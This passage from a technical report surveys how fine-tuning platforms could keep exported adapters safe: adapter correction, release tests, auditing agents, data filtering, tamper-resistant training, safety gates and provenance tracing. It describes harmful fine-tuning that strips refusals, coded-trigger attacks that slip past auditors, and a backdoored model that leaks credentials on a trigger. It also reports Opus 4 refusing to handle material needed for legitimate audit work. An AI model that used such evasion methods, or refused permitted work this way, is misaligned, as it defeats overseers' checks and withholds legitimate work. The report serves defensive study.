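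After export, the customer has the weights these methods produced but not the methods themselves, so no shares or penalties will protect the model if the retailer trains it on next year's tickets with ordinary software. Nguyen and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of what could happen if some of the new data are harmful. When they kept only the flattening from the first stage and then trained in the ordinary way, 13.0% of answers were harmful, compared with 1.2% for the full method. With Booster, an earlier method that flattens the loss in nearly the same way, harmful answers rose from under 2% to 44% as the amount of training data grew.

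The flattening also changes the base model's weights. A platform that offers adapters for download would have to include that change in the download, because an adapter trained on the modified weights could behave differently on the public ones.

### Correcting a finished adapter

If the platform has trained an adapter in the ordinary way, it can still try to repair it. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, described an early method that needs no new data or training. It starts from two versions of the same model, one with instruction and safety training and one without, and subtracts one from the other in each layer:

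V = W(aligned) − W(unaligned)

Hsu and colleagues treat V as the direction in which alignment changed the model's weights. This is a rough approximation, because V reflects everything the model learned while becoming a chatbot, not just its refusals. Many developers publish both the base and chat versions of their models.

Let ΔW be the change that the adapter makes to a matrix, and let ‖ ‖ mean the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The platform then takes three steps for each layer:

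1. Calculate C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖ and multiply the adapter's change by it, giving CΔW. This is the part of the change that lies along the alignment direction.
2. Measure how similar the two matrices are: s = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖CΔW‖), where the top line multiplies matching entries and adds the results. A value of 1 means the same direction.
3. If s is below a chosen threshold, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

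Take the small rank-1 adapter from section 3, and suppose that alignment changed only the top left entry of the matrix:

```
V  = | 1   0 |       ΔW = | 0.2  -0.2 |       CΔW = | 0.2  -0.2 |
     | 0   0 |            | 0.4  -0.4 |             | 0     0   |
```

Here C equals V, and s is about 0.45. The platform would delete the second row of the adapter's change at a threshold of 0.5, but would keep the whole change at 0.35, the threshold Hsu and colleagues used for one of their tasks.

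The main results are for Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-4 scored answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5, and the untuned model averaged 1.06. The task score is either the overlap with a reference summary or a rating of general chat quality out of 10.

| Training data | Harmfulness, uncorrected | Harmfulness, corrected | Task score, uncorrected | Task score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
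| Harmful examples only | 4.66 | 1.06 | 4.54 out of 10 | 6.34 out of 10 |
| Summaries and some harmful examples | 2.63 | 1.30 | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| Summaries only | 1.27 | 1.06 | 49.6% | 51.0% |
| Harmless general instructions | 2.25 | 1.09 | 5.06 out of 10 | 5.62 out of 10 |

The last row is good evidence that a correction can help honest customers. After training on harmless instructions, the model failed to refuse 87% of harmful requests, and the correction reduced this to 7%.

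In the test reported in the first row, Hsu and colleagues corrected every layer, and the result almost exactly matches the untuned model, which scored 1.06 for harmfulness and 6.31 for chat quality. The correction may have nearly deleted the adapter. The formula makes this plausible because C also rescales what it keeps. Its scaling factors, one for each row of the matrix, add up to ‖V‖, so if the aligned and unaligned models are close together, most of the adapter's change shrinks to almost nothing. That is fine for an adapter trained only on harmful examples, but a customer with a legitimate task needs the platform to correct as few layers as possible.

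The share of layers that need correcting depends on the model. About 11% was enough for Llama-2, but Llama 3 8B needed about 35%. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which presents a later correction method, also applied Safe LoRA to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, searching for a suitable threshold between 0.1 and 1. A platform that offers dozens of base models would have to repeat this search for each one.

Because the platform exports only the corrected matrices, the customer can't recover the deleted part by changing the adapter's strength. But a customer who kept the training data can train a new adapter without the correction. Like inspection, the correction has to cover every checkpoint the platform offers for download.

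### A test before release

A release test compares the tuned model with its base model and blocks the download if the tuned model is too much worse. Microsoft tests tuned models on Azure before customers can deploy them. A platform that allows export would have to run its test before issuing the download link.

The simplest version uses two scores. The platform gives both models the same harmful requests and the same general questions, and releases the adapter only if

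refusal rate after ≥ refusal rate before − 10 points, and

capability score after ≥ capability score before − 5 points.

These margins are only examples. They would have blocked the medical adapter that Seth and colleagues trained, which lost nearly 30 points on refusals but only 2 on its exam questions.

The second condition matters because a model can appear safe just because it performs poorly at everything. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs with Surgery, only 1.5% of the model's answers were harmful, but it solved just 19% of the mathematics problems, compared with 68.5% in their main test.

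The number of test questions limits how small a change the gate can detect. If the refusal rate falls from 90% to 80% on n requests, the margin of error on that 10-point fall is roughly

1.96 × √((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / n).

The margin of error is about 17 points with 35 requests, as in Kaplan's test, so the fall could easily be chance. It is about 5 points with the 330 requests that Qi and colleagues used, which is precise enough to enforce a 10-point limit when the fall is large, but not when it is close to the limit.

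If an adapter fails, the platform could correct it and test it again, or retrain it with some refusal examples. It could also release the adapter with its scores and a warning. That might be enough for the retailer, which can put a filter in front of its chatbot. If the platform already suspects the customer, withholding the file is the better choice. The gate is the only measure in this section that can leave an attacker without an adapter, though the attacker may be able to train another one elsewhere.

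### Auditing agents

Testing a model on a fixed list of harmful requests misses misbehavior that appears only under particular conditions. An attacker can train a model to refuse harmful requests unless they take a certain form, and the platform's standard test won't include requests in that form.

The audit agent mentioned in section 5 addresses this by searching for the right form. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave the agent, Claude Sonnet 4, access to the training data, the original model and the tuned model. The agent looks for suspicious patterns in the data, tests them on both models and gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. In some cases it worked out a code from the training examples, wrote a harmful request in that code and decoded the tuned model's answer.

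The researchers tested the agent on eight malicious fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones, auditing each job 20 times. All 13 used OpenAI's GPT models, and the malicious training data had passed ordinary content moderation. The next table shows the share of malicious-job audits in which the agent flagged the job, at two false-alarm rates.

| What the agent could use | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
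|---|---|---|
| Questions to the two models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A fixed test of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, questions and a test adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools, including summaries of the data and code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The agent caught almost nothing when it could only question the models. This is a problem for a service like Tinker, which may never hold a complete dataset. To audit such jobs properly, the platform would have to keep each batch of data until the audit was over. (Schulman works at Thinking Machines Lab, which runs Tinker.)

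The false-alarm rates are uncertain because they come from only five harmless jobs, each audited 20 times. A rate of 1% is therefore one false alarm in 100 audits. Even if the repeated audits were independent, the true rate could be around 5%, or about 5,000 false alarms across the 100,000 jobs in section 5. A platform would need to test the agent on hundreds of different harmless jobs before relying on it.

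Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. One benign job trained a model on a language with little available text, and the tuned model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. Egler and colleagues count a high score for such a job as an error because they were looking for attackers, but a platform that wants to warn honest customers about accidental damage would count it as a success. Such a platform should therefore use the agent's evidence about the model to decide whether to warn the customer, and its evidence about the data to decide whether to investigate them.

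Running several audits reduces the risk from one agent fixating on the wrong clue. A supervising agent that reviewed ten audits, each limited to inspecting the data and querying the models, detected 49.4% of malicious jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. This takes more than ten times as much work per job, so a platform might reserve it for the largest base models, for which attackers would find it hardest to train an adapter on their own.

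A more capable auditing agent might also do better. Egler and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 over the larger Opus 4 because Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse to work with some of the dangerous material, so a platform may need special access to use the best available auditor. Attackers will also adapt, for instance by writing training data to mislead the agent. The researchers tried to distract it and failed, but they expect a skilled attacker might succeed.

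### Looking for signs in the weights

The platform always holds the finished adapter, even if it never received the dataset as a whole. A detector that worked from the weights alone would therefore suit services where customers write the training loop. Egler and colleagues didn't give their agent access to the weights, but they suggest doing so as a next step, for example to compare the model's internals before and after tuning.

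Safe LoRA's similarity score, which compares an adapter with its corrected version, is one possible starting point for detecting unsafe adapters. Hsu and colleagues found that an adapter trained only on harmful examples differed greatly from its corrected version, and they took this as a sign that training had moved the model in an unsafe direction. This was an extreme case, and it doesn't provide a detection rate. Adapters trained on harmless instructions also needed correction, so a low score may indicate lost refusals but not whether the customer intended to remove them.

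Sink divergence looks like a weaker detector, because it requires running the model on sample texts and its signal is small. When Liu and colleagues raised the harmful share of the data from 0% to 50% in models trained with Lisa, the number of heads with positive divergence rose from 553 to 580, out of about 1,000. A platform would need to know how much this count varies among harmless jobs before it could set a threshold.

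Weight-based detection does not yet have a false-alarm rate that a platform could use to plan a release gate. It could help choose which adapters to audit, since a mistake there would waste only computing time.

### Changes after the test

A test result applies to one adapter on one set of base weights. The retailer might later combine its support adapter with one for product descriptions, and the combination may be unsafe even if each adapter is safe on its own.

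Two adapters that each pass a safety test can be unsafe when used together. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever an internal score is above 1, and the base model gives a particular harmful request a score of 1.5. One adapter lowers the score by 0.3 and another by 0.4. The model still refuses with either adapter alone because the score stays above 1, but it answers with both because the score falls to 0.8. Each adapter passed its test because it lowered the score by less than the base model's safety margin of 0.5, but together they lower it by 0.7.

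In a real model, a change in one layer alters the input to every later layer, so the effect of two changes together can be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The platform can't calculate the combined effect from two sets of test scores.

Testing every combination of adapters becomes impractical as their number grows. Twenty adapters for the same base model make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, not counting variations in the strength of each adapter. The platform also can't test its adapter with ones that the customer later trains or downloads elsewhere.

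An honest customer can address this by repeating the test on the final combination, if the platform provides the test questions and original scores with the adapter. The platform should also state which base weights, adapter strength and number format it tested, so the customer knows which changes require a new test.

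## Protection built into the base model or withheld from the download

An exported adapter runs only with its base model. If the base model's weights lack some dangerous knowledge, every adapter for that model starts without that knowledge, no matter which computer runs it.

A platform can influence whether this protection is used by choosing which base models it will tune. A customer can get around that choice by downloading a different public model and tuning it elsewhere. The choice therefore matters only while no equally capable model without the protection is public, and it matters most for models that few people can tune on their own.

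Model developers have more influence, because they decide what goes into the weights and whether to publish all of them.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A language model learns most of its facts in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses a very large collection of text. Refusal training comes later and leaves those facts in the weights. Pretraining data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before training starts, so the model doesn't learn from them.

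The best-known test comes from EleutherAI, a research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They removed biology texts that serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons, such as papers on modifying viruses. Their full filter has two steps:

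1. A program searches each document for a list of terms, such as "pathogen", and keeps any document with fewer than two of them.
2. A classifier scores the remaining documents and removes those above a threshold.

The stronger version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search caught. This removed 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The weaker version used the classifier in the final stage and removed about 5% of documents there. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

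The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but scored no better than chance on the harder of two sets of biology questions.

Further training on harmless text didn't give the filtered model the missing biology knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add to a finished model to disrupt its internal processing of dangerous material. This is an advantage of filtering for honest customers, whose ordinary tuning can weaken a model's refusals but shouldn't teach it virology.

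O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models on the kind of biology they had removed, changing all the weights in some tests and using adapters in others. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 updates and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The test ended there, so it doesn't establish how much training an attacker would need.

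That much computing is cheap. Training Qwen3-8B, a slightly larger model, on 300 million tokens would cost $132 at Tinker's November price. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 updates can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle, because the harmless stand-in dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. Export weakens this obstacle because one person can collect the data, train an adapter and share it.

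### What filtering doesn't cover

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on each one with and without its abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A customer who runs an exported model can supply dangerous information through a search tool.

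O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model might add little for a person who can find the right documents, because that person could read them without it. This is a fair point about experts, but a novice may need help understanding them. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it worse at using text supplied to it. No combination of defences in the study withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the information.

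Filtering also affects what a model knows but not what it is willing to do. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text without gaining lasting protection. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to be abusive or comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge. A retailer that started from a filtered model would still have to check whether its adapter had made the model more willing to help with fraud.

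It is also unclear how well filtering works on highly capable models. The *Deep Ignorance* models had no chat training, and the researchers stopped pretraining once the models were good enough to show filtering's effect on a standard biology test. Thinking Machines Lab considers filtering promising for biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental findings. But it warns that a model with strong general reasoning might work out what the filter removed, and it calls the approach "an active research question rather than an established solution".

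A platform that wanted to favour filtered models would struggle to tell which had been filtered well. By 2025, several large developers had said that they filtered their pretraining data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked.

### Later tests of filtering

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested the same idea on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, with medicine as the stand-in subject. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens, which keeps the harmless parts of a document. They calculated that, at the largest size, an unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of the computing to predict medical text as well as the document-filtered model, and less than a seven-thousandth to match the token-filtered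 one.

They then trained the filtered models on medical text until these models predicted it as well as an unfiltered model did. They compared this with retraining a model after unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. At the largest size, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much retraining as the unlearned one, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. This supports filtering, but the advantage for document filtering is far smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found. Larger models also needed less retraining relative to their original training.

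Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made it easier to train a model to refuse questions about the filtered subject, contrary to the worry that a model might need to know a subject in order to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, a token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

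To make filtering more durable, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and then used some of them as negative examples, with regular updates during pretraining that lowered the probability of the medical text. In their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, the protection from filtering alone lasted for only 0.10 million tokens of medical retraining. With the extra suppression, it lasted for 2.09 million, about 20 times as long.

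Glarou and Jaggi note that the larger of the two amounts is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Training on that much data would cost 92 cents, even at Tinker's price for tuning Qwen3-8B.

Part of the gap between 0.10 million and 300 million tokens probably comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions. A model might get better at predicting articles by learning their style before it learns many of their facts. The subjects, filters and model sizes also differ, so the studies don't directly contradict each other.

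Filtering seems to outlast safeguards that developers add later, but the evidence doesn't support a single figure for how long it lasts. All three studies also used models far smaller than those that are hardest to tune without a platform. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the results carry over to models trained on biological sequences, and measures how much computing it takes to recover a filtered ability in such models.

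### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make later harmful training fail, even though the model already has the unwanted ability. Section 6 described methods of this kind that a platform can use while it controls the training. A developer of open weights has to apply the protection before release and can't enforce anything afterwards.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen such defences and found two broad aims. Some are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but are meant to ruin its general abilities in the process, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

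Many of the fifteen simulate an attack during the defender's own training. They minimise

L(θ) + λR(θ′)

where θ is the model's weights and θ′ is what those weights become after the simulated attack. L is low when the model is safe and useful at release. R is a penalty on the attacked model, and λ sets how much it counts. If the aim is to prevent harmful learning, R is high when the attacked model complies with harmful requests. If the aim is to ruin the model, R is high when the attacked model still works normally.

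The other defences make refusals stable under small changes to the model, scramble its internal representation of harmful material, or train it so that learning harmful answers interferes with its ordinary skills.

#### Why the protection erodes

Zloczower and colleagues argue that all these methods prepare for a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a few simulated steps. Suppose a defence works while the weights stay within a distance of 1 of their released values, and each harmful update moves them 0.002 further in the same direction. A test of 100 updates moves the weights by 0.2, so the defence appears to work. After 500 updates the weights reach that limit, and later updates can work normally.

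The developer can't solve this by simulating a longer attack, because the developer has to commit to one defence before release, and the attacker can see the released model before choosing how long to train.

To test the argument, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to each of four models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They trained every defended model on harmful examples at three learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights, for a total of 72 runs. Each run made three full passes through the examples, or 3,375 updates. An automatic judge scored how useful the answers to harmful requests were, from 0 to 1, and 600 general questions measured capability.

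In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372. With Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the defences had almost no lasting effect. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

The results were less uniform on the other models. Here are four of the runs at the highest learning rate:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
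|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr-7B | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3-8B | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr-7B | No more than 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

Vaccine and VAA are both designed to keep refusals stable under small changes to the model, while CTRAP is designed to ruin the attacked model. CTRAP largely failed on Zephyr, which became harmful and kept most of its ability. VAA did greatly reduce the attacked model's capability on Qwen3, to about the level of random guessing on a four-option test.

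VAA on Zephyr is the one clear success, since harmfulness stayed low at every learning rate. However, honest users would have received a much weaker model from the start than the undefended Zephyr, which scored 0.664 for capability.

All 72 runs got worse, but that count includes a rise of only 0.022. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination once, with one set of harmful data, and didn't test any defence that relies mainly on scrambling the model's representation of harmful material. Their results don't show whether VAA on Zephyr would survive a longer attack. But they didn't tailor the attack to any defence, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

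A platform shouldn't treat a tamper-resistant base model as a lasting safeguard for its exports, though the protection may stop someone who makes one short attempt to get around it.

### Protecting part of the model

If no change to public weights lasts, a developer can try to keep some weights out of the user's control. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose releasing a model with most weights open for tuning but a small safety component fixed.

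The component is a gate after the model's last main layer. Training works backwards from the model's output, so a gate in this position can stop a harmful example from changing any of the layers before it. For each token, it takes the list of numbers h that the model has computed and returns

y = (hPhᵀ)h

where P is a fixed matrix. Every term in the gradient that passes back through the gate contains hP. If hP is zero, the gradient is zero too, and the model learns nothing from that token. Huang and colleagues collect harmful examples and choose P so that hP is close to zero for them.

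Here is a gate for lists of only two numbers:

```
P = | 0   0 |      harmful: h = (2, 0)    hP = (0, 0)
    | 0   1 |      safe:    h = (1, 2)    hP = (0, 2)
```

The harmful example has no effect on training. The safe one does, but the gate also multiplies its numbers by hPhᵀ = 4, giving y = (4, 8). A second component reverses this by dividing y by the cube root of yPyᵀ. That is the cube root of 64, or 4, so the result is (1, 2) again and the model's answers don't change. (If hP were exactly zero, the output would be zero and nothing could restore it. In practice hP is only very small, and the gate blocks any example for which the size of hP relative to h falls below a threshold.)

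Huang and colleagues tested the gate on Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B with three sets of harmful examples. Without the gate, tuning on these examples raised the success rate of harmful requests from 1–7% to 21.5–78%. With it, the rate didn't change in any of the six combinations of model and example set. The gate let through all the harmless training examples in four combinations but blocked 21% and 31% of them in the other two.

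These results are much weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers assumed that the defender already held examples covering the attacker's data, and they set the threshold to block all of them. A training run can't change the model if the gate blocks every example, so the unchanged success rates follow almost directly from the set-up. The researchers also considered only small attacks, with about 100 harmful examples and a single graphics card.

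The gate is less reliable outside those conditions. When Huang and colleagues continued training on data unlike the examples used to set the threshold, small updates left the gate working, but large ones reduced the share of harmful examples it blocked from 100% to zero. The gate also gets harder to build as the number of harmful examples grows. An exact version could cover between 13 and 91 examples, depending on the model and dataset. An approximate version could cover several hundred, but at 500 it let through only a little over 60% of harmless examples in the one case tested.

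#### What enforcement would take

The design depends on nobody removing the gate. Huang and colleagues exclude any attack that deletes, bypasses, replaces or retrains it, arguing that this would take far more resources than ordinary tuning. That claim needs proof, because the two components cancel each other out when the model answers a question, so the model would work just as well without them.

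Huang and colleagues suggest freezing the gate, encrypting it, or blending it into neighbouring parts of the model. Freezing works only if the user's software respects it. Encryption requires special hardware or a server under the developer's control to decrypt and run the gate without revealing it. Blending would make the gate harder to find and remove, but they describe their attempt as a preliminary feasibility check and haven't measured how much work removal would take.

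The approach would do little for a platform that tunes models that are already public, because a customer could load the exported adapter on the original base weights, which have no gate. It would need a developer to release a new model only in its protected form. The researchers also tuned the model's last few layers directly, so the gate's effect on an adapter is untested.

### Keeping the whole base model back

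A developer can withhold the base model and still let customers download their adapters. The customer has the adapter's matrices, A and B, but not the base matrix W that they modify. The customer also can't work out the input to most layers, because that input depends on all the earlier layers. The adapter therefore can't produce answers until someone with the base weights loads it.

Every request therefore still goes to the company that runs the base model. That company keeps the controls that normally end when an adapter is exported, and it can refuse to load a particular adapter. Offering this download gives up much less control than offering an adapter for a public model, provided the platform doesn't also offer merged models.

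The customer gets correspondingly less. The retailer would have a backup in case the platform deleted its copy, and could perhaps move the adapter to another company licensed to run the same model. But the retailer couldn't run the adapter on its own server or keep using it after the developer retired the base model.

Apple's adapter toolkit, released to app developers in 2025, is a partial example. A developer trains an adapter for the language model built into Apple's devices and exports it as a file. An app loads the file through Apple's software, which runs the base model on the user's device and applies Apple's safety checks. Each adapter works with only one version of the base model, so the developer has to train a new one when Apple updates the model.

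Apple's toolkit included a copy of the base model's weights because developers needed them to train adapters on their own computers. Developers depended on Apple's software and permission to use an adapter inside an app, but they already had the files needed to run the model elsewhere. A platform that trains on its own servers can withhold more, because the customer never needs a copy of the base model.

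#### What an adapter for a closed model still gives away

The adapter file reveals part of the base model's architecture. The dimensions of A and B give the dimensions of each matrix they modify, and an adapter that covers every layer also shows the number of layers. Some developers of closed models keep these details secret.

The customer can also change the adapter's strength or combine it with another adapter without having the base weights. If the platform lets customers upload adapters, it should test every uploaded file, even if it trained the original.

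The protection lasts only as long as the base model stays closed. If someone leaks the weights or the developer publishes them, every adapter that customers have already downloaded becomes usable, and the platform can't recall any of them. A platform that allows downloads while the base model is closed should inspect each adapter as if the base model were already public.

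## Tracing exported adapters and removing copies

Suppose a model that writes convincing phishing emails appears on a public model library, and a platform suspects that one of its customers trained it. The platform's training records can link a customer to a training job, but the platform also needs to link the published file to that job. Four kinds of tool can help with this.

| Tool | What the platform records at export | What someone checks later | What a match proves |
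|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | A short code computed from the file | Whether the found file gives the same code | The two files are identical |
| Cryptographic signature | The hash, signed with the platform's secret key | Whether the signature fits the file and the platform's public key | The platform signed exactly this file |
| Watermark or fingerprint | A hidden pattern put into the adapter, and the customer it belongs to | Whether the found model or its output contains the pattern | The model probably contains that customer's adapter |
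| Derivation test | The adapter or its training data, with nothing added | Whether two models are more alike than unrelated models would be | The models probably share an origin |

### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters. The word "Hello" gives a code that begins 185f8db3, and "hello" gives one that begins 2cf24dba. Two different files almost never share a code, so files with matching codes are almost certainly identical. Any change to a copied file produces a new code, so a mismatch is little evidence that a file wasn't copied.

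Customers often change their files for legitimate reasons. On Tinker, they have to rename the adapter's matrices before most software will load it, and merging an adapter produces a completely different file. A platform could record hashes of the download, the renamed version and a standard merged model, which would catch people who repost any of these files unchanged. Each hash takes up only 32 bytes, so the platform can keep it long after deleting the adapter.

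A signature links the hash to its signer. The platform signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. NVIDIA signs models in its NGC catalogue this way. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, publishes a common format for model signatures, which it developed with contributors from Google, Microsoft, Meta and other companies. OpenSSF plans to let signatures include details such as a model's version and the sources of its training data.

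The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, distinguishes integrity claims, in which a named party attests that a model has a particular hash, from provenance claims, which describe the process that produced the model. A platform could make both claims about the retailer's adapter by signing the file and a statement that it came from a particular fine-tuning job on Llama 3.1 8B. The signature would prove that the platform made the statement, but not that the statement was true.

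Signatures help people prove where a model came from. For example, the retailer could use one to show a new hosting company that its adapter is the one the platform trained. But someone who wants to hide a model's origin can publish it without the signature, and this arouses little suspicion as long as so many legitimate files are also unsigned.

The signature on a Tinker download link authorises the download but doesn't cover the file's contents. Thinking Machines Lab doesn't mention a hash or signature for the weights in its download instructions, so a customer who wants a hash would have to compute it after downloading the file.

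### The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance

Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend signatures in a joint paper for companies that run open-weight models. Scovetta (2026) announced the paper on 16 October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the paper advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior". They should first use a signature to confirm that the file they received is the one its developer published, and only then test how it behaves. If a model has no signature, they should record its integrity as an open risk.

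The paper's reason is that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". In a recent experiment, the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics card to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The altered model leaked a software project's credentials when it encountered a particular trigger. A test that never includes the trigger would miss the backdoor, but a signature check would immediately show that the file differed from Alibaba's.

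The order of the checks makes sense, but provenance can't replace testing. If an attacker had put the backdoor in the training data, the platform would still sign the resulting adapter as its own. A signature would also be valid on an adapter that accidentally weakened the model's refusals.

Microsoft and NVIDIA also advise companies to keep monitoring a model after deploying it, for instance for new variants and changes to the repositories that distribute it. They recommend input filters, output moderation, rate limits and other controls that a company can update faster than it can retrain a model. Help Net Security reports that the paper sorts the risks into five categories and 30 narrower types.

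NVIDIA followed this on 1 December with Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for measuring and reducing those risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that Artificial Analysis has built NVIDIA and Microsoft's list of risks into a public index of model safety, which tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests. A retailer could use these tools on its own adapter.

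All this advice is for the organisation that runs the model. It suits the retailer but gives a platform no way to find or restrain a customer who ignores it. The paper itself states that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once other people hold the weights.

### Watermarks in adapters

A watermark is meant to survive changes to an adapter that would stop its hash from matching. The platform trains a hidden pattern into the adapter and can use a different pattern for each customer, so that it can trace a copy to an account.

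Much of the work on adapters concerns image generators. *AuthenLoRA* (2025) describes a watermark that appears in the images an adapter helps to produce, so an investigator needs only the images. A small extra component adjusts the adapter to carry a new message without retraining, which would suit a platform with thousands of customers. However, the marks are more visible than those that other tools add to finished images, and the adapter files are larger than usual. *LoRA-Key* (2026) also proposes a watermark for text-to-image adapters.

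A false match could lead a platform to accuse the wrong customer, so the length of the code matters. Suppose a watermark has 32 bits, each a 0 or a 1, and a platform has issued 100,000 codes. If reading an unmarked image gives random bits, the chance that they match some customer's code is

100,000 / 2³² ≈ 0.002%.

Editing an image can damage a few bits of its hidden code, so the platform might accept up to three errors. Each code then has 1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960 = 5,489 acceptable versions, which raises the chance of a false match to about 12%. A 64-bit code with the same tolerance would reduce that chance to below one in a billion. A platform that checks many images therefore needs a long code, which may be harder to hide.

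*LoRAGuard* (2025) covers both language and image models and puts the watermark in the model's behaviour. The owner trains the adapter to give a particular response to certain inputs, then sends those inputs to a suspect model and checks for that response. Because people can subtract an adapter from a model as well as add it, the method trains in two responses, one for each case. It is also designed to keep the watermark working in models that combine several adapters.

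The reported success rate is nearly 100%, but the language model in the tests was Flan-T5-large, which is small and old. The image tests used Stable Diffusion with ten adapters, each of which the researchers had trained on about ten pictures. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about a current chat model that someone has compressed or trained for another week.

A platform should treat a missing watermark as no evidence either way, because later training might have weakened the responses that reveal it. *LoRAGuard* goes too far in treating the absence of both responses as a sign that the suspicious model doesn't use the owner's adapter.

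Customers may also object to this kind of watermark. A secret response to a secret input is technically a backdoor, even if the response is harmless. The retailer would reasonably want to know about it, and an auditing agent like the one in section 6 might flag it. A platform using such watermarks would have to disclose that they exist, but not the inputs that reveal them.

### Testing whether one model derives from another

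Derivation tests work without a watermark. They compare models and ask whether the similarities are too strong to be a coincidence.

Cisco has released a free tool of this kind, described in Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). The tool first compares the two models' architectures and classifies the models as related if the specifications are identical. If the result is unclear, it compares features of the weights that tend to survive fine-tuning, such as the relationships between the numbers that represent different tokens.

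The first step is the weaker one because identical specifications don't prove that anyone copied the weights. A developer can copy a published architecture exactly and train new weights from scratch.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) provides a stricter method. Before training, developers fill a model's matrices with random numbers, and traces of these starting values remain in the finished weights. The test calculates how likely the similarity between two models would be if they had started from separate random values. The researchers compared all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The test still worked when one model had been fine-tuned for a long time. A second version is designed to withstand attempts to disguise the weights and can also find which parts of two models share an origin.

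These tests can establish that the phishing model comes from Llama 3.1 8B, but thousands of other models come from it too. The features that survive fine-tuning help identify the base model because they are nearly the same in every version tuned from it. To identify the customer, the platform has to look at what fine-tuning changed.

#### Comparing the changes

If the found model is a merged one and the base model is public, the platform can subtract the base weights and compare what remains with the adapters it has stored. It can score each pair with Safe LoRA's similarity measure, on which 1 means the same direction. Take the small adapter from section 3 and two models that someone might find:

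```
stored:  | 0.2  -0.2 |    half      | 0.1  -0.1 |    combined with    | 0.4   0 |
         | 0.4  -0.4 |    strength: | 0.2  -0.2 |    another adapter: | 0.8   0 |
```

At half strength the score is still 1, because scaling doesn't change the direction. The combined model scores about 0.71 because its second adapter is as large as the first and unrelated to it. A hash would fail to match in both cases.

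Further training would lower the score gradually. Carelessly merging the adapter into a 4-bit model could leave almost nothing to compare, but it would also remove much of the adapter's effect.

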